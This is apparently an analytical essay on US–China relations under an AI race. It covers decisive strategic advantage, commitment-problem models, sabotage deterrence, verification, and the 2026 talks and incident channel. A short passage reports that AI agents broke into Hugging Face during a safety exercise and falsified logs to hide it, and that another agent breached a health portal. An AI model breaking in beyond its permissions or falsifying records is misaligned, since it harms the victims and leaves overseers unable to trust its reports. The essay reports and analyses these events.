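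In *Cultural Evolution* (2018), Inglehart warned that AI could replace even highly educated people and send most of the gains to a small elite. He thought only government action would prevent this, and he expected insecurity to bring back xenophobia even in rich countries. Mousseau's theory implies that people who can no longer sell their labour would depend on whoever pays them an allowance, which would move a contract-intensive economy back towards patronage. This danger would depend largely on whether the law guaranteed the allowance or a ruling party could withhold it.

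Shared growth could have the opposite effect. If AI made medicine, housing and education cheap and governments spread the income widely, more Americans and Chinese would grow up secure than ever before. Neither country is well prepared to do this. Many Americans lose their health insurance with their jobs, and elderly people in the Chinese countryside live on basic state pensions of around $30 a month. Even with generous policies, Inglehart's mechanism would take a generation because it depends on how secure people are as children. A child born in 2026 will reach the age of senior officials in the 2070s, while mass layoffs could change an election within two years.

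## Whether AI shifts power too fast for trust

The economic and social changes that might make Americans and Chinese more tolerant would take a generation. The most serious objection to a security community between AI rivals is that they will not have that long. AI may give one state a decisive strategic advantage, and a state that expects to fall behind has a reason to act while it still can. The leader could promise not to abuse its lead, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards. Trust could make up for the lack of enforcement, but the quickest reconciliation Kupchan studied in detail took eleven years, and the balance of power in AI might shift in two or three.

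If this argument is right, Washington and Beijing will reach the most dangerous moment while they are still rivals. But each of its steps is open to doubt.

### A decisive strategic advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely, so a better missile or a richer economy would not be enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of dominance that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could disable those weapons too, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down every missile.

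If AI systems took over AI research, a lead of a few months might grow into one that no rival could close. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes how the first state to have such systems could use them to build better ones, which would do the research faster still.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even this would undo nuclear deterrence, in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Fearon argues that a state with AGI would still have to destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one that survived. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse such an attack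 on the real target.

A hypothetical example shows how hard it would be to destroy a rival's whole arsenal. If an attacker has to destroy 300 weapons and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If AI cut the failure rate to one in a thousand, that chance would rise to about 74 per cent, still leaving a one-in-four risk that at least one weapon survives. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. A cyberattack on the command system might disable many weapons together, but Fearon expects governments to keep such systems off outside networks. They could also add decoys or hide bombs in the attacker's country in advance.

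Fearon's argument is stronger on conquest than on Taiwan. He accepts that AI could improve the targeting of ordinary missiles, and that this might help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. He also compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. An AI lead that is far from decisive could therefore matter in a dispute over Taiwan, which is the dispute most likely to lead to war.

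A large lead may also be hard to keep. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI rivals would stay close behind even if developers matched the project's security. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their essay for Kreps and colleagues, also expect no long gap between the major powers. But a country that steals a model still needs chips to run it, and China has fewer advanced chips than the United States.

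Believing that AI can provide a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if the belief is wrong. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote another of the essays, argues that leaders act on what they believe about AI. After AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the achievement to American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. But Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field. That scepticism probably makes China less likely to panic for now.

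### The commitment problem

In a 1995 article, Fearon asked why states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. One of his answers was that a shift in power can cause war by creating a commitment problem. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise that it won't exploit its later strength.

Suppose two states share a prize, such as influence over a region, that yields 1 unit of value a year. Both value next year's yield at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole prize is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If they fought a war, the winner would keep the whole prize permanently, and each side would lose 1 from the fighting. If they are equally strong today, each has a 0.5 chance of winning, so war is worth 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 to each. Sharing the prize equally is worth 5 to each, so they should prefer to share.

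Now suppose one of them knows that its chance of winning will fall to 0.1 next year. War would then be worth 10 × 0.1 − 1 = 0 to it, so it would gain nothing by fighting even if its rival left it with nothing. This year, the rival can give it at most the whole year's yield of 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 to the declining state, while war now is worth 4, so it attacks.

The rival would like to prevent this by promising to continue sharing equally. But next year it could take the whole prize, worth 10, and keeping the promise would leave it with only 5. Both sides can see this in advance, so they fight even though neither has misjudged the other's strength or wants a war for its own sake.

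Trust can change the result. Suppose the declining state believes with probability q that its stronger rival will still leave it half the prize. That half is worth 5 next year, or 4.5 today, so peace is worth 1 + 4.5q. The declining state prefers peace once q reaches two-thirds. In a security community, such as the one between Canada and the United States, q is close to one.

The example assumes that both sides know the odds, that the shift takes a single year, that a war settles the matter for good and that nothing short of an attack can stop the shift. It also assumes that leaders care only about the average outcome. Changing the cost of war or the speed of the shift makes a large difference to how much trust the declining state needs:

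| Change to the example | Lowest q at which peace is as good as war |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| War costs each side 3 | 22% |
| War costs each side 4 or more | 0% |
| An attack with the same odds costs each side only 0.2 | 81% |
| The fall from 0.5 to 0.1 takes eight years at an even pace | 0% |

Nuclear weapons make war more damaging to both sides, so two nuclear powers can stay at peace with little trust. This deterrence works in the model as it did in the Cold War. But a government needs more trust to hold back if it believes a covert attack could achieve what a war would, with little harm to itself.

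A slow shift helps because the declining state loses little by waiting. If its chance of winning falls only to 0.45 in the first year, war next year would still be worth 3.5 to it, so its rival must leave it with at least that much. Peace can then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, slightly more than war now. Slowing AI down, as Amodei proposed for other reasons in September 2026, could therefore partly substitute for trust if it also slowed the change in relative power.

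Doubt about whether power will shift also favours peace. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it and whether Americans would use it to destroy another government. In the example, the declining state prefers peace as long as its risk of ending up with nothing is below one-third. If Beijing saw a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, the risk would be at most 30 per cent, and China would prefer peace even if it did not trust the United States at all.

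### Whether declining powers strike first

Governments have considered preventive attacks on major rivals more often than they have carried them out. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

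The best evidence against the objection is the decline of the Soviet Union, which fell behind the United States in the 1980s and lost its empire without attacking. He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Understanding change in times of crises* to argue that the order among great powers can change peacefully. They expect nuclear deterrence, weapons that favour the defender and the growing influence of smaller states to prevent a major war between the United States and China, though they do not rule out a large war over Taiwan. They accept that this could change if a single power had a foolproof offensive weapon, but think that is unlikely soon because technology spreads quickly.

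The Soviet case fits the example above, since the decline took years and an attack on the United States would have been suicidal. It is weaker evidence about a shift that takes only months. Much of the peace that He and colleagues forecast also depends on the threat of mutual destruction, so it would be peace through deterrence, which the two countries already have.

A declining state has choices besides war. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies pay for the discoveries and then copy them, in which case it would be foolish to destroy American laboratories rather than spy on them. If China did interfere, it would probably begin with sabotage it could deny. The objection is therefore more convincing as a prediction of covert attacks than of open war, although covert attacks could lead to open war.

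### Telling military from civilian AI

How much a state fears a rival's lead depends partly on what it thinks the rival will do with its AI. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, uses the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily a technology's military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, each state has to plan for the worst, which intensifies the security dilemma.

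Some of the difficulty is technical. Vaynman and Volpe observe that AI works through software and data, which an army can adapt faster than it can rebuild a factory. A drone network that monitors crops could, with small changes, scout a battlefield. AI can also remove visible signs of military purpose. A crewless warship could look like a cargo ship until it fired a missile.

Kot adds that the same technology can look more or less threatening depending on who owns it. If a government can order private companies to help it, foreigners will worry about what those companies build, especially if civilian and military industries share people, suppliers and research. Since the 1990s, Washington had generally allowed sales of dual-use goods to civilian customers in China and refused those that would directly strengthen the Chinese army. As Xi Jinping tied companies more closely to national security,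 American officials found it harder to tell civilian customers from military ones, and the chip controls of October 2022 applied to the whole country.

Kot admits that a single case cannot establish a general theory. A simpler explanation of the case is that Washington wanted to hold back a competitor, whoever its customers were. Still, Beijing could apply Kot's reasoning to the United States, whose defence department has given contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Political arrangements are at least easier to change than the nature of software, and a government could reassure its rival by keeping military AI projects separate from civilian ones. However, it would then lose quick access to its best civilian models.

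### Speed and clarity

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks rapid progress could make relations steadier. In her essay in a joint publication with colleagues, she argues that the danger is a long wait for AGI, during which governments do not know what their rivals can do. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises. Once AGI existed, leaders could use it to simulate a crisis and see how the other side might interpret a blockade or a military exercise. If both sides' simulations gave similar results, diplomats would have a common starting point.

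Better forecasts would help prevent wars that begin in misunderstanding. But the two states in the example above understand each other perfectly and fight because of what they know. A reliable forecast that China was about to fall permanently behind would remove the doubt that might otherwise have kept China at peace. Fearon also questions whether AI could forecast wars well, because there are too few comparable cases to test its predictions.

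Kreps assumes that governments can tell roughly how far along their rivals are from published test results or estimates of computing power. Competition may make companies and governments less willing to reveal their progress. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in another of the essays that competition also makes developers careless. He writes that developers used to sometimes hold finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test them.

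The essayists disagree about how much time remains. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Vaynman and Volpe expected AGI around the early to mid-2030s, Mueller not before the 2030s, and Kreps in 15 to 30 years. If a reconciliation began in late 2026 and moved as fast as the one between Britain and the United States, it would end in 2037, which is too late on most of these forecasts.

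But AGI will not change the balance of power on the day it arrives, because armies would still have to buy equipment, train people and reorganize. Mueller expects this to take more than a few years. To keep the peace during the shift, rivals need only enough trust to make waiting better than attacking, not a finished security community. Beliefs can also change quickly after unmistakable conduct, as Western views of the Soviet Union did within about two years of Gorbachev's announcement of troop cuts. The timing objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a mature community will form before AGI, and until one does, peace will have to depend on something other than deep trust. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that rivals can take the early steps.

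### Demonstrated restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten another state's survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a preventive war with China would be disastrous even for the winner. They identify two obstacles. A penalty that would deter the United States today might mean little once AI had made it far richer and stronger. American intentions might also change, either because new leaders take office or because power changes the current ones.

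These obstacles weaken Kupchan's remedy, in which a state makes a sacrifice to reassure its rival. The sacrifice reassures only if a predatory state would rarely make it. A predatory state that expected to dominate the world in three years would gladly give up disputed territory if this prevented an attack in the meantime. If predatory and well-meaning states were equally likely to withdraw, the rival would learn nothing about a state's intentions from its withdrawal. Patell and Guest conclude that a sacrifice cannot distinguish restrained states from aggressive ones if a state bears the loss whatever it does later.

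A better signal would carry a penalty only if the state broke its promise. In the example of the declining state, the stronger rival gains 5 by taking the whole prize instead of half, so the penalty would have to be at least 5, or half the value of the prize. Public embarrassment is unlikely to be that large a penalty, particularly if voters approve of the result.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many smaller measures. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials known for caution, and Congress could take back some control over the use of force. The wording of any new law would matter because an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end in an hour. A 2014 bill on war powers would not have covered such an attack, since it defined a significant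 conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week.

Their bolder ideas come closer to taking the choice away from the United States. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. It could also build weapons that work only after an enemy has fired, or systems that shut down its own data centres if it strikes first. But a dominant United States might seize the chips, either side might fool the sensors that detect a first strike, and engineers could build new weapons without the restrictions. An American president also seems unlikely to agree to any of these ideas.

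These proposals concern American restraint, and Patell and Guest leave other countries to later research. China would find several harder to copy, because it has no independent legislature to restrain its leader and outsiders see little of how he makes decisions.

The milder measures could help a security community form. If officials, soldiers and engineers spent years working under rules that treated China's survival as settled, some might stop seeing its overthrow as their concern. The chips held abroad would be closer to hostages. They might prevent an attack, but by deterrence, since the state would be holding back for fear of losing them.

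### Verified agreements

A treaty could limit both sides if each could check the other. Vaynman and Volpe think such a treaty is almost impossible for AI in general, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or its car industry. But to find out what an advanced AI system can do, inspectors might have to examine its software, training data and uses, and so learn military and commercial secrets. Few governments would allow such inspections, and a treaty without them would be easy to break.

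Brundage is more hopeful because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialized chips. Only a few factories make the best ones, and each chip can do a limited number of calculations per second. Inspectors could therefore try to account for how a country used its computing power, and special hardware might confirm certain facts about a model without exposing the rest. Brundage calls the computing power that inspectors can't account for "dark compute", and even a small share could be dangerous. If a country had two million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 95 per cent of them, 100,000 would remain unaccounted for, about as many as xAI's data centre in Memphis had when it opened in 2024.

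Checking the models a government declares would not be enough to establish trust. Patell and Guest note that China would need to know both that these models could not or would not help to destroy it and that no secret models existed. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also cheaply remove its safeguards, so a model that passes an inspection may behave differently the next day.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep AI's military uses recognizable rather than to limit AI itself. Military systems could, for example, run on separate hardware and networks. They point to long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in similar ways in the early 1960s. Later the missiles went into hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed on open launch pads. But the superpowers did this to protect their missiles,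 not to reassure each other, and an army that gains by using civilian AI has an incentive to keep military and civilian systems together.

Nuclear history suggests that rivals might accept limits when neither side is dominant. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to a study that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it appeared to preserve American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. This implies that an AI agreement would be easier to reach while China is close behind than after one side has pulled away. But a close race also gives each side hope of winning, and Hatz cites a model in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

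Inspections can help form a security community or only manage a rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missiles and stayed enemies, whereas Argentina and Brazil set up joint inspections after their relations had already begun to grow friendly. An agreement between the United States and China is helping to form a community if their engineers solve problems together and the governments gradually feel less need to check, but not if each government treats every inspection as a chance to spy. Hatz also reports research on nuclear safety which found that sharing the more complex technologies required considerable trust beforehand, so AI engineers may have to start with simpler ones.

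### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to restrain each other by force if they cannot do it by agreement. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, a state that made a bid for AI dominance would have its project sabotaged by rivals, first through covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, through strikes on data centres. No state would try, because each would know this. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this deterrence already exists, and want governments to stabilize it by making clear how they would escalate, placing data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

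Delaney divides the argument into three claims, with the United States ahead and China threatening sabotage. The claims are that China would expect superintelligence in American hands alone to leave it nearly powerless, that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and that the United States would give way instead of risking a world war. He puts the chances at 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each estimate assuming that the earlier claims hold, which gives about 25 per cent for all three. Raising or lowering every estimate by ten points would change the result to 39 or 15 per cent. On these figures, it would be unwise to rely on sabotage to keep the peace, though it may well happen.

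One weakness is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. A company can enlarge its training runs a little every month, so there may be no single event, like a nuclear launch, to respond to. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter, and gives the example of Russia, which remains cautious even though it does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft. That may hold for aircraft, which both sides can see, but AI projects also fail for ordinary reasons, and a frightened government could mistake an accident for an attack. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 might help prevent such mistakes.

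Deterrence by sabotage also requires each side to stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that people who favour it should oppose the strictest security for data centres, so that rivals can look inside and interfere without missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want strong protection for AI models against terrorists and other criminals, who could also exploit weak points that let Chinese intelligence in.

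If both governments feared sabotage enough to slow down together, they could gain time. They would need ways to check on each other, and Delaney thinks the arrangement could last for years only if those checks worked. NATO also began in fear, but its members feared an outsider rather than one another. The closer precedent is the 1972 treaty on missile defence, which also relied on mutual vulnerability and did not save détente.

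While the threat lasts, this peace is a clear case of deterrence, because each side must keep preparing to attack the other's laboratories. The standoff would also be harder to end than a nuclear one. A government that wants better relations can let satellites confirm that it has withdrawn its tank divisions, but it cannot prove that it has removed all the malicious code it spent years hiding in its rival's data centres.

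## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to such talks in California. The Americans, from the White House and the State Department, wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese, led by a foreign ministry official, protested against American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

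Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It required little of them, since neither is known to have planned to give up that control, and nobody can verify that they keep it. It also leaves both free to use AI in early warning, where a false alarm could push a human leader to order a launch. Still, the statement was new for China, which had not joined the United States, Britain and France when they made a similar promise in 2022.

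### From Beijing to Washington

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The talks began in September as part of the trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took on a subject that diplomats and security officials had handled in Geneva. It helps that trade negotiators meet often, but the AI talks could now collapse if the tariff truce does.

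After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, each government published its own list of results. Both lists include a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

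A second, less visible difference is over the meaning of words both governments used. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity", and by September both sides had added "respect". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained the three terms in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He said that respect covers each country's territorial integrity and choice of social system, and that fairness means not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". Accepting these definitions would commit Washington to tolerating one-party rule and giving up any attempt at a decisive lead in AI. Washington has not said that it accepts them, and Bessent still says that American laboratories must stay ahead.

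The leaders also wanted different things from the dialogue. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'* reports that Xi said at the White House that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. Sharing strengths would suit China, which is behind in AI and would like American chips.

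On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This went beyond the September texts, but it was only his expectation and did not commit either country.

### Shenzhen

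It is unclear whether the round due by November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit, and The Korea Times had read the September promise as referring to that meeting. Neither government seems to have announced separate specialist talks by late November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on the day of the meeting that the details of the incident channel were still to come.

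Accounts of the meeting differ on military AI. In the official Chinese version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the article does not mention weapons. The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the military agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

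Bessent described the agreement in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that no major operation should start without a human. The first, broader version would rule out equipment that the American navy already has, such as the Phalanx gun, which can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The second would allow an officer to order an attack and leave the rest to machines. Even the broader version might provide little human control in a fast war, since an officer whose system proposes sixty targets in ten minutes has ten seconds to consider each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless the two countries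 define which decisions humans must make.

Trump ruled out any broader agreement in his APEC speech. He called superintelligence almost completely good and said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

### How an incident channel would work

Officials answering a hotline between Washington and Beijing would need to know what had happened in an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to it.

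Neither country has quite the right rule for reporting AI incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within fifteen days, or one day if lives are in imminent danger. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents set deadlines of one to four hours for serious cases, but they were written for hacked networks rather than misbehaving AI systems. Companies may also be slow to notice incidents. OpenAI says it did not discover until 20 July 2026 that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had probably been behind an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face a week earlier.

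Such delays could make a channel harmful. Suppose Chinese investigators trace an attack on a hospital to an American data centre, and initially consider an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They expect Washington to report a real accident 80 per cent of the time, and to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident 30 per cent of the time. If a notice arrives, the chance that it was an accident rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 73 per cent. If none arrives, it falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.35), or about 22 per cent, whereas silence without a channel would have left it at 50 per cent. A government that says nothing because it does not know what its own companies' agents have done will therefore look guilty.

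The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country should be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold gives officials practice on small cases but might produce so many notices that they overlook a dangerous one. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems.

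Understanding the messages also requires technical staff, whom Triolo would place in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly opened permanently staffed centres to exchange notices of missile launches.

The hardest part of warning the other side is protecting secrets. An AI agent that breaks into a network may have found a flaw nobody knew about, and an honest warning would reveal a flaw the other side could use in its own attacks. American officials have particular reason to worry, because Chinese rules require companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. A useful notice could leave out the flaw and the name of the model, but it would have to give the time, the network addresses involved, a statement that nobody had authorized the attack, and advice on stopping it. Triolo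 thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information.

The two countries' 2015 cyber agreement is a discouraging precedent. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, and they set up a ministerial dialogue with a hotline. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, although the decline had begun a year earlier. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The two governments could use the hotline to raise complaints, but it could not make either side believe the other's answers.

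### Runaway agents as a common enemy

According to Adler and Barnett, a common threat can start the process that leads to a security community, and the incidents of 2026 look like such a threat. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Veja mentions intrusions into American government sites and similar reports about other laboratories. Xi wants AI under human control, which is close to Bessent's call for "human judgment firmly in command".

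But the agents in the best-known cases came from American companies, and the victims VOA and Veja mention were American and Australian. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the danger is American AI. Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC that American laboratories need their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A threat can bring rivals together only if each sees it as separate from the other, and at present each government sees the other's companies behind much of it.

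Even a shared threat that clearly neither side caused may not be enough to change how rivals see each other. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958 and donated well over a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the campaign from 1966. The campaign eradicated smallpox, but the Cold War continued. The agent incidents have given Washington and Beijing a reason to talk, which is all that Adler and Barnett require of a trigger, but they have not yet changed how either sees the other. A worse accident might do more, but it might also start a crisis if the country it hit mistook it for an attack.

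### Talks between experts

Scholars and former officials had been discussing these problems for years before the leaders did. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a track-two dialogue on AI and security since 2019. The experts in such talks advise governments but do not speak for them, so they can explore ideas that an official would have to reject. Several topics from the dialogue, including human control of nuclear weapons, later appeared in official statements. The dialogue may have influenced those statements, but American officials had their own reasons to raise the nuclear question.

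The two institutions have also compiled a glossary of AI terms, and experts on both sides have proposed a shared vocabulary for risks. Shared terms matter because the two governments could not agree on what to call the technology. An incident channel will not work if "loss of control" means a rogue agent to one side and a censorship failure to the other. In 2025, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than forty American and Chinese policy and company documents and found considerable agreement, for instance on making systems reliable and transparent. These are easier subjects than military AI, on which neither government publishes much.

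The most far-reaching agreement has been among scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, prominent Western and Chinese researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement listing things no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Similar groups met in Venice later that year and in Shanghai in 2025. Their agreement shows that specialists from both countries can describe the danger in the same terms. However, the participants were unrepresentative, since people who were not worried had little reason to attend.

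Wider contacts also continue. Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) reports that American party and business representatives met Chinese officials and scholars in Beijing a week before Shenzhen.

Cooperating on safety is also difficult because research that makes AI safer can make it more powerful. In 2025, Ben Bucknall and colleagues studied which technical topics rivals could cooperate on, considering whether the work would improve a rival's AI, expose secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software. They judged verification methods and common protocols to be among the more suitable topics. A way to confirm what a chip has been used for, for example, does not make anyone's model more capable. Sharing tests is riskier, because testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon requires writing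 down what that person would need to know. Bessent's hope of exchanging methods for testing models is therefore more ambitious than it sounds, although the two sides could start by sharing general procedures and withholding the dangerous questions.

### The checklist

The table applies Adler and Barnett's signs of a security community to the United States and China in late November 2026. The scores are inferences, since no published study seems to rate this pair. "Contrary" means the evidence points away from a security community.

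| Sign | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Outside monitoring | No common body checks the nuclear statement or the AI understandings | Absent |
| Intelligence and weapons purchases | American law bars arms sales to China; police share information on drug cases | Absent, apart from policing |
| Less verification | The two have no arms inspections to relax | Absent |
| Consensual decisions | A Board of Trade and an AI dialogue exist, but Washington announced new chip rules three days before Shenzhen | Weak |
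| Unfortified borders (for this pair, bases and patrols near the other's coast) | American forces use bases in Japan and the Philippines; Chinese forces rehearse blockades of Taiwan | Contrary |
| Changed military planning | Each plans for a war with the other | Contrary |
| Common definition of threat | Both name AI beyond human control and illegal drugs, but each also names the other | Partial |
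| Language of community | Both recalled their Second World War alliance, and Trump calls Xi a friend; at home he promises to stay ahead of China | Partial |
| Merged functions | None | Absent |

The United States and China do best on the signs of a security community that are easiest to produce. Their presidents have changed the language they use, which can be done quickly. On changes that would require moving ships or cancelling weapons, the evidence points against a security community.

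Talking still has some value. In February 2023 China's defence minister would not take a call from his American counterpart, and three years later the two armed forces are preparing a memorandum on crisis communication. Responsiveness has improved, but from a very low level.

### Taiwan

A dependable expectation of peace should be visible first in the dispute most likely to cause a war, which is Taiwan, but both countries have written preparation for force there into law. The American Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for selling the island defensive arms and commits the United States to maintain the capacity to resist force against it. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorizes "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities of peaceful unification run out. The American law does not require the United States to fight, and the Chinese law sets no date, but either government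 would go against its own statute if it stopped preparing.

Both countries have acted in line with the laws. In December 2025, Trump's National Security Strategy made it a priority to deter a conflict over Taiwan, ideally through military superiority. Washington announced about $11 billion of arms for Taiwan that month. A few days later, the Pentagon reported that China expected to be able to win a war over the island by the end of 2027. At the end of the year, Chinese forces spent two days practising a blockade and firing rockets into the surrounding waters.

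AI is part of these plans. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with enough uncrewed craft to stall an invasion. Liao told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponent. If both succeed, the two governments will have less time for the telephone call they are trying to arrange.

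The leaders have given each other some reassurance. Xinhua reported that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University called this an important part of the talks. Earlier presidents had said the same, but Trump's State Department removed the statement from its website in February 2025, so he was mostly restoring an old position. The White House had not yet published its own account of the meeting when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared.

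In August 2025 Trump said that Xi had promised not to invade Taiwan while Trump was president. If that is accurate, the promise expires in January 2029. The United States and China clearly fail the most important test for a security community, because Deutsch's group required expectations of peace that hold "for a long time" and across a population, and a personal assurance between two leaders provides neither.

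### Short of a nascent community

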